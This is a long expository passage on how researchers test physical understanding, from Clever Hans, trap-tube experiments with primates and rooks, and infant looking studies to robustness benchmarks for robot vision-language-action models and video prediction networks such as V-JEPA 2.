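Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst also fitted Hans with blinders and noted whether the horse could see the questioner.

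| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (did the questioner know the answer?) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers (did the questioners know the sum?) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Large blinders (could Hans see the questioner?) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Hans did well in the same blinders when he could see the questioner, so discomfort does not explain his failures when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten, who bent forward slightly after asking a question, without meaning to. Hans then began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up a little and Hans stopped. Hans was very skilled at reading people's movements, but he was not working out the answers from the numerals.

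If done carelessly, this control would have suggested that Hans could answer without visual cues. With smaller blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether the horse had peered round the edge, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. By his count, Hans was right about half the time without any visual cue, far more often than guessing would explain.

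### A tube with a trap

The trap-tube task concerns where an object will go when the subject pushes it, which is closer to the case of the kitchen arm and the glass than Hans's supposed arithmetic is. A transparent tube, open at both ends, lies on its side with a hole in its floor halfway along and a small trap below. A piece of food lies in the tube to one side of the hole, and the animal has a stick. It can get the food out by pushing from the end farther from the food, but pushing from the nearer end sends the food into the trap.

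An animal that predicts the food's path will put the stick in the end farther from the food, but so will one that has learned to do this as a rule, without taking the trap into account. The rule always works when the trap is in the middle, so success alone cannot show whether the animal is predicting the path or following the rule.

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. They gave the monkeys a tube with a trap, a hole that the food could fall into. After 140 trials each, three were still performing at chance and one had learned to avoid the trap. The experimenters then moved the trap off centre and placed the food so that pushing from the far end drove it into the hole. The successful monkey now got the food on only 20% of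 trials. Guessing would have given 50%, so she was following a rule of pushing from the end farther from the food.

The results for chimpanzees were less clear. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, and two learned the task. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues took this to rule out the distance rule and to favour an understanding of cause and effect. However, the single mistake came on that animal's first attempt, so both chimpanzees may have used the rule until it failed and then quickly learned a new one.

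Experimenters have also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap is above the food and cannot catch it. The successful capuchin went on avoiding the trap. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, whose *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) reports 27 experiments on chimpanzees, used the same control. Of the four chimpanzees in his tube study, only Megan learned to avoid the working trap. When he inverted the tube, she still pushed from the far end on 39 of 40 trials. He and James Reaux concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. More generally, Povinelli held that chimpanzees learn visible regularities but have no concepts of things they cannot see, such as gravity or force.

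### People avoid harmless traps too

Nobody had checked what a subject that understands traps would do with an inverted one. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave ten university students similar tubes containing chocolates. When a working trap left only one way to get the chocolate, the students used that way on all 50 trials. When the trap was inverted and the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the end farther from it on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. They mostly did the same in tubes without a trap, apparently because this moved the chocolate a shorter distance.

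Silva's team also showed 19 students drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which would pull in a reward. One side had a hole where it could do no harm. In two versions of the drawing, 15 and 16 of the students chose the side without the hole. Most explained that this made losing the reward less likely, so their knowledge of what holes do led them to avoid a harmless one.

The inverted tube can provide little evidence of whether an animal understands the trap. An animal that blindly follows the rule will push from the far end practically every time, and students who understood the trap did so 90% of the time. By the odds formula, seeing an animal do it therefore multiplies the odds of understanding by about 0.9, which hardly changes them. Further trials add little, because an animal has no reason to drop a harmless habit. For tests of robots, Chen and colleagues set the condition that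 the changed situation must require a different action. The inverted tube fails this condition, but the off-centre trap meets it, because an animal that repeats the old action loses its food.

A subject can also fail a well-designed test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that moved a reward through a maze with their fingers did better than apes that had to use a tool. The tool users failed to learn to avoid the traps. The suggested explanation is that watching the tool and the surface at once overloads an ape's attention. Similarly, a robot arm that can predict a slide could still fail a test because its gripper is worn.

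This affects how much a failure should count. In the invented example of the sloping shelf, one failure divided the odds of understanding by seven, assuming an arm that understood would succeed 90% of the time. Suppose a poor gripper reduces that to 40%, while an arm using the shortcut still succeeds 30% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Failing a changed task is strong evidence against understanding only if the tester has good reason to think a subject with understanding would have passed.

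### Rooks and the two-trap tube

Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton called the inverted-tube control conceptually flawed and replaced it in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006). Rooks do not normally use tools, so the stick was already in the tube and the bird only had to pull it one way or the other. The tube had two traps, with the food between them. One trap would catch the food. The other looked similar but was harmless, because the food either slid over a cover or fell through an open bottom to the bird. Avoiding traps in general did not help, because a rook had to choose between the two on every trial.

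Seven of eight rooks quickly solved this task. All seven also succeeded when the experimenters swapped one kind of harmless trap for the other. They could still have done this by recognising the trap that had caught the food before, so the experimenters tested them on two more tubes that contained only the two harmless kinds. One tube had stoppers in its ends, so the food could get out only through the bottomless trap. The other rested on a surface, so food that fell through the bottomless trap was stuck. The birds had previously got food by way of both traps, so they could not choose correctly by appearance alone. One of the seven rooks passed both tests.

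Luck is unlikely to explain the one rook's success. Even if each bird had a 5% chance of passing each tube by luck, the chance that any of the seven would pass both is below 2%. The University of Cambridge's *And you thought bird brains was an insult* presented the study as suggesting that rooks, unlike most animals, go beyond simple associations, but the hardest tests support this for only one rook. The other six may have lacked the understanding or failed for some other reason.

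Sceptics have since criticised transfer tests in general. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that experimenters assume a new task is similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that the animal must reason about causes to solve it. They add that no principle determines how similar the tasks should be. Seed (2011) writes in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* that if evolution has prepared an animal to notice the visible features that usually go with an object's function, such as an unbroken surface under food, its behaviour could look very much like physical knowledge. A robot's training could have the same effect.

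### What infants' looking shows

Young infants cannot use tools such as sticks, so developmental psychologists measure how long they look at events. An infant watches a ball roll along a platform repeatedly until she begins to lose interest, which psychologists call habituation. She then sees the ball on a changed platform, where it either stays supported all the way or rolls past the end and hovers in mid-air. If infants on average look longer at the hovering ball, researchers infer that they expected it to fall. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend this violation-of-expectation method and count thousands of studies that have used it. Researchers have since given similar tests to models trained on video.

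Critics have long suspected that infants simply look longer at whatever is visually new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. They measured two differences within the same experiments:

- Visual novelty is the extra time infants spent on the possible new event, compared with the last showing of the old one. It averaged 1.7 seconds.
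- Violation of expectation is the extra time they spent on the impossible or unlikely event, compared with the possible new one. It averaged 2.1 seconds.

Different things predicted how much longer infants looked at visually new events and at unexpected ones, which would not be expected if they were reacting only to visual change. Infants who lost interest faster during habituation looked longer at what was visually new, but their speed did not predict how much longer they looked at the unexpected event. The effect of unexpectedness was smaller in older infants, whereas age made no clear difference to the effect of visual novelty. One of two statistical checks suggested that some unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. Correcting for such a bias reduced the effect of unexpectedness from 0.29 to, at the lowest, 0.17 standard deviations.

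These results make it hard to maintain that infants react only to visual novelty, but they do not show that the other process involved is knowledge of physics. Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that researchers make two weak inferences, from longer looking to surprise and from surprise to knowledge. People stare out of fear or desire too, and surprise does not require any particular piece of knowledge. Paulus also cites a model by Schöner and Thelen that reproduced some classic findings about infants' knowledge of objects using only activation and inhibition, without any concept of an object.

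Paulus's other main objection is that older children, sometimes older by several years, have failed search tasks and verbal tests of abilities that researchers credit to infants based on their looking. Defenders answer that searching and speaking demand more than looking does. Paulus asks how anyone could refute the method if every failure on another measure can be explained this way. Any such explanation needs its own test, and the finger maze suggests how to run one. Researchers removed the supposed obstacle there, and the apes did better.

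Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish predicting an event from using that prediction to control action. An infant may register that a ball should have fallen without being able to use this to decide where to reach. Longer looking does not even establish that she predicted the fall, since she might notice that something is wrong only after seeing the ball hover. Some evidence does link looking to action. *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) defends the method partly by citing other measures of behaviour and brain activity. In a 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy seemingly pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. A general preference for novelty does not explain why the infants' actions suited the particular oddity they had seen.

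### Morgan's canon and the double standard

Disputes about horses, rooks and babies are often about which of two explanations to prefer when the evidence fits both. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him do it by accident at first and gradually get better, but a passer-by who saw only the finished skill might have thought that the dog understood latches.

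Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that Morgan wanted the least mental explanation that is still fair to the evidence, but that later readers turned his canon into a ban on mental explanations wherever a behaviourist one is possible. The encyclopedia entry *Morgan's canon* (2019) explains that Morgan also thought we have to judge animal minds by our own, the only mind we know at first hand.

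Someone who follows the canon starts the odds formula with low prior odds of understanding. This is reasonable where we already know that the simpler process is at work, as we do for a robot that engineers trained to copy demonstrations. Where we don't know this, it is less clear why the simpler explanation should be more probable. A parent deciding whether to let the arm work above a cot has another reason to be sceptical, because wrongly crediting it with understanding could hurt a child. That risk is a reason to demand more evidence before relying on the arm, but it isn't evidence that the arm lacks understanding.

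Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, objects that the canon guards against only one of two biases. It corrects people who overestimate animals' abilities, but not those who compare animals with an exaggerated idea of what humans do, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". His remedy comes from David Hume, who held that we should explain the same behaviour in the same way in people and animals.

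Inverting the tube makes the trap harmless. Students were still not indifferent to it, although experimenters had expected indifference from a creature that understood traps. When Horner and Whiten (2007) gave children the task with a working trap, three- and four-year-olds struggled and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not these had any effect, while five- and six-year-olds mastered it.

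In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner applies his objection to research on machines too. He complains that critics examine a neural network's performance closely but rarely ask how the human scores used for comparison were produced. To apply his standard to the kitchen arm, a tester could ask people to operate it remotely, seeing only what its cameras show, and put glasses on the same sloping board. If they broke as many glasses as the network did, its failures would be weak evidence that it cannot predict that a glass will slide.

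## Tests that change the scene or the instruction

Like Pfungst with Hans, robot researchers change the situation to find out what a good performance depends on. In a simulator, they can rebuild a scene thousands of times and change one thing, such as the camera's position, a bottle's location or the wording of the instruction. Many control networks that succeed in over 90% of attempts turn out to rely heavily on repeating what demonstrators did in a familiar scene. Changing an object's weight or friction tests more directly whether a robot foresees the effects of its movements, but the results are harder to interpret than they look.

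### Recognising a task and handling its physics

Chen and colleagues give a precise form to their objection that a rising success rate can have several causes. They describe a robot's control network, or policy, as

a ~ π(a | z_sem, z_phys)

which means that the choice of action a depends on two things. The semantic part, z_sem, is what the network extracts from the image and the instruction: which objects are there, how they are arranged and what the goal is. The physical part, z_phys, covers properties such as mass, friction and the geometry of the surfaces that touch. According to Chen and colleagues, claims about what current VLAs can do depend on an untested assumption:

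π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

The assumption is that once the network has recognised that it must put a mug on a shelf, it has enough information to choose the movement. This is harmless if every mug is alike, but it fails if one of two identical-looking closed mugs is full of ball bearings and needs a firmer grip.

Chen and colleagues describe three levels at which the source of a robot's success remains unclear. At the first, which they call attribution, recognition, physical skill and practice in a similar scene can each produce the same success. Recording the stage at which a robot fails helps only a little, since an arm that drops a mug halfway may have misread the task or gripped too loosely.

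Even if we knew that the arm handles physics well, we would not know where it learned this. It could have learned it from internet images and text, from robot recordings, or from both, and the usual tests don't control for any of these sources.

Some vision-language models can recognise that an instruction is impossible to carry out. Training them further on robot recordings, so that they can control a robot, may erase this ability. A test that includes only feasible instructions would not reveal the loss.

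They propose varying one part while holding the other fixed. To test recognition, the tester leaves the mugs alone and changes the instruction. To test physical skill, the tester changes the mass, friction or shape so that the robot needs a different movement, as with the sloping shelf. A combined test uses instructions such as "pick up the heavier cup". The tester first scores whether the robot chose the right cup and, if it did, whether it handled the cup properly. This is demanding when the two cups look alike, because the robot would have to lift both and remember which was heavier.

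### Can images and text teach physics?

Chen and colleagues claim that z_sem "cannot, in principle" contain the physical part, however much image and text data developers train on. This is right about the weight of a particular closed mug, which people can't see either. It is less convincing about physical knowledge in general. Plenty of text mentions that anvils are heavy and wet tiles are slippery, so a network that recognises a cast-iron pan has some information about its likely weight. The boundary between the two parts is also unclear. Whether a glass is full seems to be a fact about both what the camera shows and the glass's mass.

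The claim can apply only to the vision-language model before robot training, since Chen and colleagues themselves list robot recordings as a possible source of physical understanding. But it is unclear how much the recordings teach. Demonstrators may grip a heavy mug more firmly, but a network can learn to copy this only if its input shows some difference between heavy and light mugs, such as a slight sag of the arm. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimpleMemVLA* that most general-purpose VLAs base each decision on a single image or less than a second of video. A few seconds after lifting the mug, such a network no longer has the images from the lift that might have shown how heavy the mug was.

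The main argument still holds without the claim about images and text. The paper's full title says that nobody can verify physical reasoning in VLAs, but the paper's conclusion is only that the usual tests have neither confirmed nor refuted it, and that better tests could.

### A benchmark that rewards repetition

Much of the evidence comes from variants of LIBERO, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a simulated arm moves household objects. It has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite focuses on where objects are, the Object suite on which object to take, and the Long suite on jobs with several steps. In the Goal suite, the scene stays the same and the tasks differ mainly in the instruction. Developers usually take a network already trained on other robot recordings and fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks.

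In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that the test tasks repeat the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal are identical, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts almost too small to see. An arm that replayed the demonstrated movement would do nearly as well as one that checked where the bottle was. Both explanations in the odds formula therefore predict a high score.

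Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten networks on LIBERO tasks after making one of seven kinds of change:

- moving the external camera or changing its field of view
- starting the arm in a different pose
- rewording the instruction
- changing the lighting
- changing the textures of the table and background
- adding blur or other noise to the images
- adding objects or moving the target

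Some networks' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. UniVLA's fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The stronger networks' success rates fell much less when the background changed.

These seven changes don't all test the same thing. Moving the camera, dimming the light or blurring the picture doesn't change the correct movement. A network that fails these tests may still contain good knowledge of how bottles behave but be unable to work out where the bottle is. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) report that their own network's score fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The network had learned to convert a target's position in the picture into an arm movement, and that conversion holds only for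 one camera position. People operating an arm through a displaced camera might also need time to adjust.

Changing the robot's starting pose or the objects' positions is more informative, because the old movement no longer works. Fei and colleagues tested two changes in layout separately. Adding objects to the table hardly affected five of the networks, but moving the target reduced success considerably. They conclude that the networks had memorised places more than they had learned to recognise objects. The networks do use their cameras, though, because success fell to almost zero when every picture was blacked out. With only the external camera blacked out, three networks still had success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% using a camera on the wrist.

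### Objects that move or disappear

Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, and the arm reached for the spot where the object had been during training. Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.5, still succeeded in some attempts until the shift reached roughly 0.4 units. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts, while the two older models never succeeded.

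Zhou and colleagues also took the object away. Told to put the salad dressing in a basket when there was no salad dressing, the arm went to where the dressing usually stood and closed the gripper on air. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They present these as examples and don't report how often each happened. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a more systematic test, in which a network was shown one object at a time, was asked for either that object or another, and made 20 attempts at each combination. The paper reports "almost unconditional grasping behavior" after fine-tuning, and suggests that fine-tuning gradually distorts the link between words and objects that the vision-language model started with. Tests that use only feasible instructions would miss this kind of loss.

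If a robot reaches for an object that has been removed, that is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because no action could succeed and the demonstrators probably never showed it how to decline. In this respect the test resembles the inverted trap tube, where the animal loses nothing by keeping an old habit. Reaching for the old spot while the bottle stands in plain view 20 centimetres away is stronger evidence, because the robot could have completed the task by looking.

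### New instructions in familiar scenes

Changing the instruction in an unchanged scene shows whether the words affect what the arm does. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce where the training instruction had asked for alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup.

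In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how well networks do without instructions. On the standard LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with instructions and 51.7% without them. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, went from 97.1% to 69.1%. But on the Goal suite, both scored about 10% without instructions, which is what a network would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks. Fei and colleagues had reported a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues found it still succeeded in 85% of attempts. The later result makes more sense, because the picture doesn't show which task is wanted in the Goal suite.

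A high score without instructions is not a fault in itself. A person who had seen the same table fifty times, always with the same request, would also know what to do without being told. A network trained by behaviour cloning might never learn to use the instruction if each scene in the recordings comes with only one task. The picture then determines the task, so the network can copy the demonstrators just as well without the instruction.

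Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to find out what happens when the instruction does matter. Its 50 tasks pair LIBERO's familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. Some tasks involve objects that had only been background, and others involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers scored contact with the requested object separately from task completion.

| Network | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
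|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the missing salad dressing, because the robot could have succeeded but did something else. Yet a lack of skill explains only part of the failure. When the experimenters removed the old task's object from the scenes of one suite, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. As with the apes in the finger maze, taking away an obstacle revealed an ability that the first test had hidden.

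Fang and colleagues then tried to strengthen the effect of the instruction. At each step they calculate one movement with the instruction and one without it, and combine them:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

If the instruction "take the left cup" shifts the planned movement two centimetres to the left, setting ω to 1.5 shifts it three centimetres. Setting ω much higher spoils the movement. The method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% when the same network planned the movements with and without the instruction. Success reached 21.7% when a separate network, trained only on images and movements, planned the movement without the instruction. The robot performed the old task in 36.2% of attempts, down from 60.9%. This drop was larger than the gain in success on the new tasks, where nearly four in five attempts still failed.

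The same problem appears on a real arm. One test used three identical white cups in a row, and the training data held 20 demonstrations with the middle cup but only one each with the left and right cups. π0.5 touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right. Across all the real scenes, the remedy raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. More balanced data also helped. When the training data had no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, the robot never did it in ten trials. It succeeded in two out of ten with one demonstration and eight out of ten with two. It improved less on the left and right cups, where two demonstrations led to four successes out of ten for the left cup and two out of ten for the right.

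Such networks do take some notice of words. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the original instruction but added irrelevant clauses to it. One extra clause made OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every time, although Fang and colleagues had found that it completes more than two thirds of the tasks with no instruction. Unfamiliar words can evidently disrupt its movements, even though words don't reliably guide it to the requested object.

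### Right object, wrong movement

Tsagkas and colleagues found an almost opposite failure on a real robot. They collected demonstrations of two skills at a time, each with its own object. For example, the robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana five centimetres back. Then they asked it to rotate the banana. Each attempt could earn one point each for dealing with the right object, using the right skill and completing the task.

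Across four such scenarios, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the pairs it had practised and 38.2% on the swapped ones. It usually went to the right object but repeated the movement it had practised with that object, so it moved the banana back. Choosing the right object earns a third of the points, so a score of 38.2% means that it almost never performed the requested skill.

In Fang's trials the robot often chose the wrong object, and here it made the wrong movement with the right one. Both results are consistent with the network reproducing whichever combinations the demonstrations contained. In the carrot and banana data, the movement could be predicted from the object alone.

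Such shortcuts can be avoided. Tsagkas and colleagues built a network that receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate channels, and they hid its detailed image features half the time during training. The network scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs. In one scenario, the complete network scored 94.4%, but it scored only 58.3% without the hiding and 55.6% when the skill came before the location.

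SimpleMemVLA is another counterexample. It receives up to about a minute of video of what has already happened, and Yin and colleagues edited this video to see whether its behaviour would change appropriately. When they masked one completed pick-and-place action, the network's count of completed actions dropped by exactly one. When they spliced in evidence from another attempt, the robot went for the target shown there. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 58.3% of trials at one task and 70.0% at another, both of which require the robot to act after the crucial evidence has disappeared. Recorded events clearly influence the network's choices, but the edits concern only what has already happened, so they don't establish that it predicts what its next movement will cause.

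### How newer networks do

Results on the LIBERO-Plus changes have improved a good deal since 2025. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboSeed* that a VLA called ABot-M0, evaluated in October 2026, succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the standard tasks and 80.03% over 10,030 changed ones, without any training on the changes. Tsagkas and colleagues quote an overall figure of 84.6% for π0.5. The table's results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT come from Fei and colleagues.

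| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| Starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 76.6% | 60.8% |
| Instruction wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 79.1% |

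Different teams ran these evaluations, so small differences between columns mean little, and ABot-M0 attempted each changed task only once. The networks still do worst when the camera position or starting pose changes, but a drop from 97% to 77% is much smaller than one from 94% to 7%. Modest changes of scene no longer always make these networks fail.

Robustness to changes in the scene does not guarantee that a network follows instructions. π0.5 succeeded in 84.6% of attempts when the experimenters changed the scene and kept the task. On LIBERO-CF, where they kept the scene layouts and changed the task, it succeeded in only 13.2%.

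Other changes still lower success rates. *LIBERO-MOR*, published in November 2026, tested seven networks under 22 kinds of disturbance. Their success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbance and from 40% to 63% with it. Hiding part of the picture reduced success the most, to about a third of the undisturbed rate on average. Delaying the networks' commands reduced it to a little under half.

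Nearly all these figures come from simulation, which can make robots look worse or better than they are. Tsagkas and colleagues found that LIBERO's "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, so having learned what real cream cheese looks like doesn't help a network find it. The figures also describe networks fine-tuned on a small set of scenes, most of which almost determine the task on their own. The same networks might follow instructions better after training on more varied recordings. In Fang's real trials, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of attempts with a cube and 60% with a toy basketball, neither of which was in its fine-tuning data. Four of its five failures with the cube came from falling back on the practised behaviour.

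### Changing mass, friction and shape

The results so far don't answer the question about the mug full of ball bearings. One of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR does change how objects behave. It multiplies their mass and friction by random factors, which range from a half to two at the strongest setting. Averaged over the three strengths tested, the seven networks kept 69.7% of their undisturbed success, making this one of the three least damaging disturbances.

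These results may not show that the networks adapt fairly well to physical changes, because a gripper that closes firmly will probably lift a soup can of half or twice the usual weight with exactly the same movement. If so, a network can pass by repeating its usual movement, and the test does not meet Chen, Manchester and Chen's condition that success must require a different action. The failures are also hard to interpret, because some objects may have become too slippery for that gripper to hold with any movement. The tester could check this by having a person operate the simulated arm.

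Moving objects make a better test. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated arm must catch up with moving objects. The training covers friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5 and speeds up to 0.75 metres per second, and the test goes beyond both ranges. An object on a slippery table slides farther, so the arm must reach for a different place even though the instruction is the same. An arm that succeeded only within the training ranges would probably have learned typical paths. Success outside those ranges would be better evidence that the arm predicts motion, although an arm that reacts quickly enough could also follow the object without predicting its motion.

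Trials with real robots also provide some evidence. In those cited by Chen, Manchester and Chen, RT-2 identified and approached the right object but could not control a rolling pen or cope with a banana's displaced centre of mass. RT-2's developers blamed the limited range of movements in its robot data. They may well be right, but the same failures would be expected if recognising an object doesn't tell the network how the object will move. The failures with PhyDEX's look-alike cubes fit that second explanation too.

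Tsagkas and colleagues found a similar limit with shape when they replaced the corn and aubergine in one scenario with unfamiliar objects, such as a drinks can and a tube of toothpaste. Their network performed the requested skill every time, but its task completion rate fell by 16.7 percentage points. All the additional failures occurred because the new shape required a path that the demonstrations had not covered. So even the network that had learned to separate skills from objects did not reliably adapt a skill to a new shape.

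Walking robots show that learned control can cope with hidden physical properties when its training requires it. In *RMA: Rapid motor adaptation for legged robots* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation while varying properties such as friction and the load it carried. A second network learned to estimate the combined effect of these properties from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot could then adjust within a fraction of a second on slippery, rocky or soft ground. It did not need to recognise ice or sand, because it could estimate their effects from how its legs responded.

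An arm with this ability could pass the test that Chen, Manchester and Chen propose by detecting that a mug is heavier than usual and tightening its grip. But it might only be reacting to a load it already senses, without forecasting anything. To distinguish reacting from forecasting, a tester could have the arm lift two closed mugs that look identical but differ in weight, put them down, and then choose which one to place on a flimsy shelf. Reacting once the shelf gave way would be too late, so the arm would have to choose before moving either mug again, using what it had learned from lifting them.

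## Tests of whether machines predict physical outcomes

When a robot arm chooses between two similar-looking mugs, observers can infer its prediction only from its choice, and a weak gripper can make the arm fail even if the prediction was good. Some researchers therefore test predictions more directly. They compare a machine's predictions with what happens, let it choose movements by their predicted results, or ask it in words what could go wrong. A machine that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Meta's video network V-JEPA 2 has controlled robot arms in laboratories that were new to it, but it does little better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones.

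### Possible and impossible videos

V-JEPA 2 does not predict pictures. It turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict the representations of parts that its trainers have hidden. To test it, researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method used with infants. They cut a clip into short windows, give the network the beginning of each window and have it predict the representation of the rest. The prediction error is

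E = average of |predicted representation − actual representation|

Researchers calculate a network's prediction error, E, for two clips that match except that something impossible happens in one of them. They count the network as right if E is larger for the impossible clip. They often call E "surprise", but it measures only how far the prediction was off.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,416 simulated videos that tests whether machines predict physical outcomes. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying on is possible only if the path is clear, and changing course is possible only if it is blocked. A network that predicts one of these movements less accurately than the other, whether or not the path is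 blocked, will be right about the videos with one path and wrong about those with the other, so it will score 50%, the same as guessing.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

Three people rated each clip, and the majority rating was used. Bordes and colleagues asked Gemini, a language model that also accepts video, whether the events were plausible. The machines' scores on the main set are, if anything, too high, because the researchers reported each machine's best result from many settings.

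V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% shows that a near-perfect score on simple scenes can mean little. It is harder to tell what the networks lack, because in IntPhys 2 the crucial object always disappears from view for a while, and some of the networks process only 16 frames at a time. A network that loses track of a ball will fail even if it has learned that balls don't pass through bricks. Testing the networks on the same events in full view would help to show whether they lose track of objects or haven't learned the physics.

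Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each setting, they made one version in which the sphere stops at the height of the platform and one in which it keeps falling. The sphere can stop on the platform but not over the opening, where nothing holds it up. V-JEPA 2 received the first quarter of each clip and predicted the rest.

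Across 256 variants of the scene, the network's average error was larger when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This would happen if the network predicted that the sphere would keep falling regardless of what was underneath. Someone who tested only the opening would have concluded that the network knows unsupported things fall, but on the platform its error was larger for the physically correct outcome.

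The matched pairs also make the task easier than it would be for a robot. A robot sees only one version of events, so it would need a fixed limit above which an error counts as a warning. Hristov and colleagues set such a limit using 24 separate scenes, but it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which the sphere came to rest on the platform. Purely visual changes also affected the error. In tests with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and other videos, repeating a single frame raised the error and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

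A network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches of each video where the impossible event becomes visible, and compared the error in those patches with the usual average over the whole picture. One network, trained on video from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and small children, was right about 66 of 150 pairs by the usual average. In 19 of these, the error in the marked patches gave the wrong answer, so the right answer came from differences elsewhere in the picture. In another 24 pairs, the marked patches gave the right answer but the average did not.

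These figures come from early in training. By the end, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. But they had agreed just as often before the network learned anything, so their agreement is not evidence of physical knowledge either.

Video generators face a different task, because they have to draw the outcome. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested six of them, including Sora and Runway, with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They found physical understanding "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". They also expected rapid advances, so their result is a poor guide to what the latest generators can do. It is still a reason not to infer physical understanding from realistic images, since a generated spill can have perfect reflections and run uphill.

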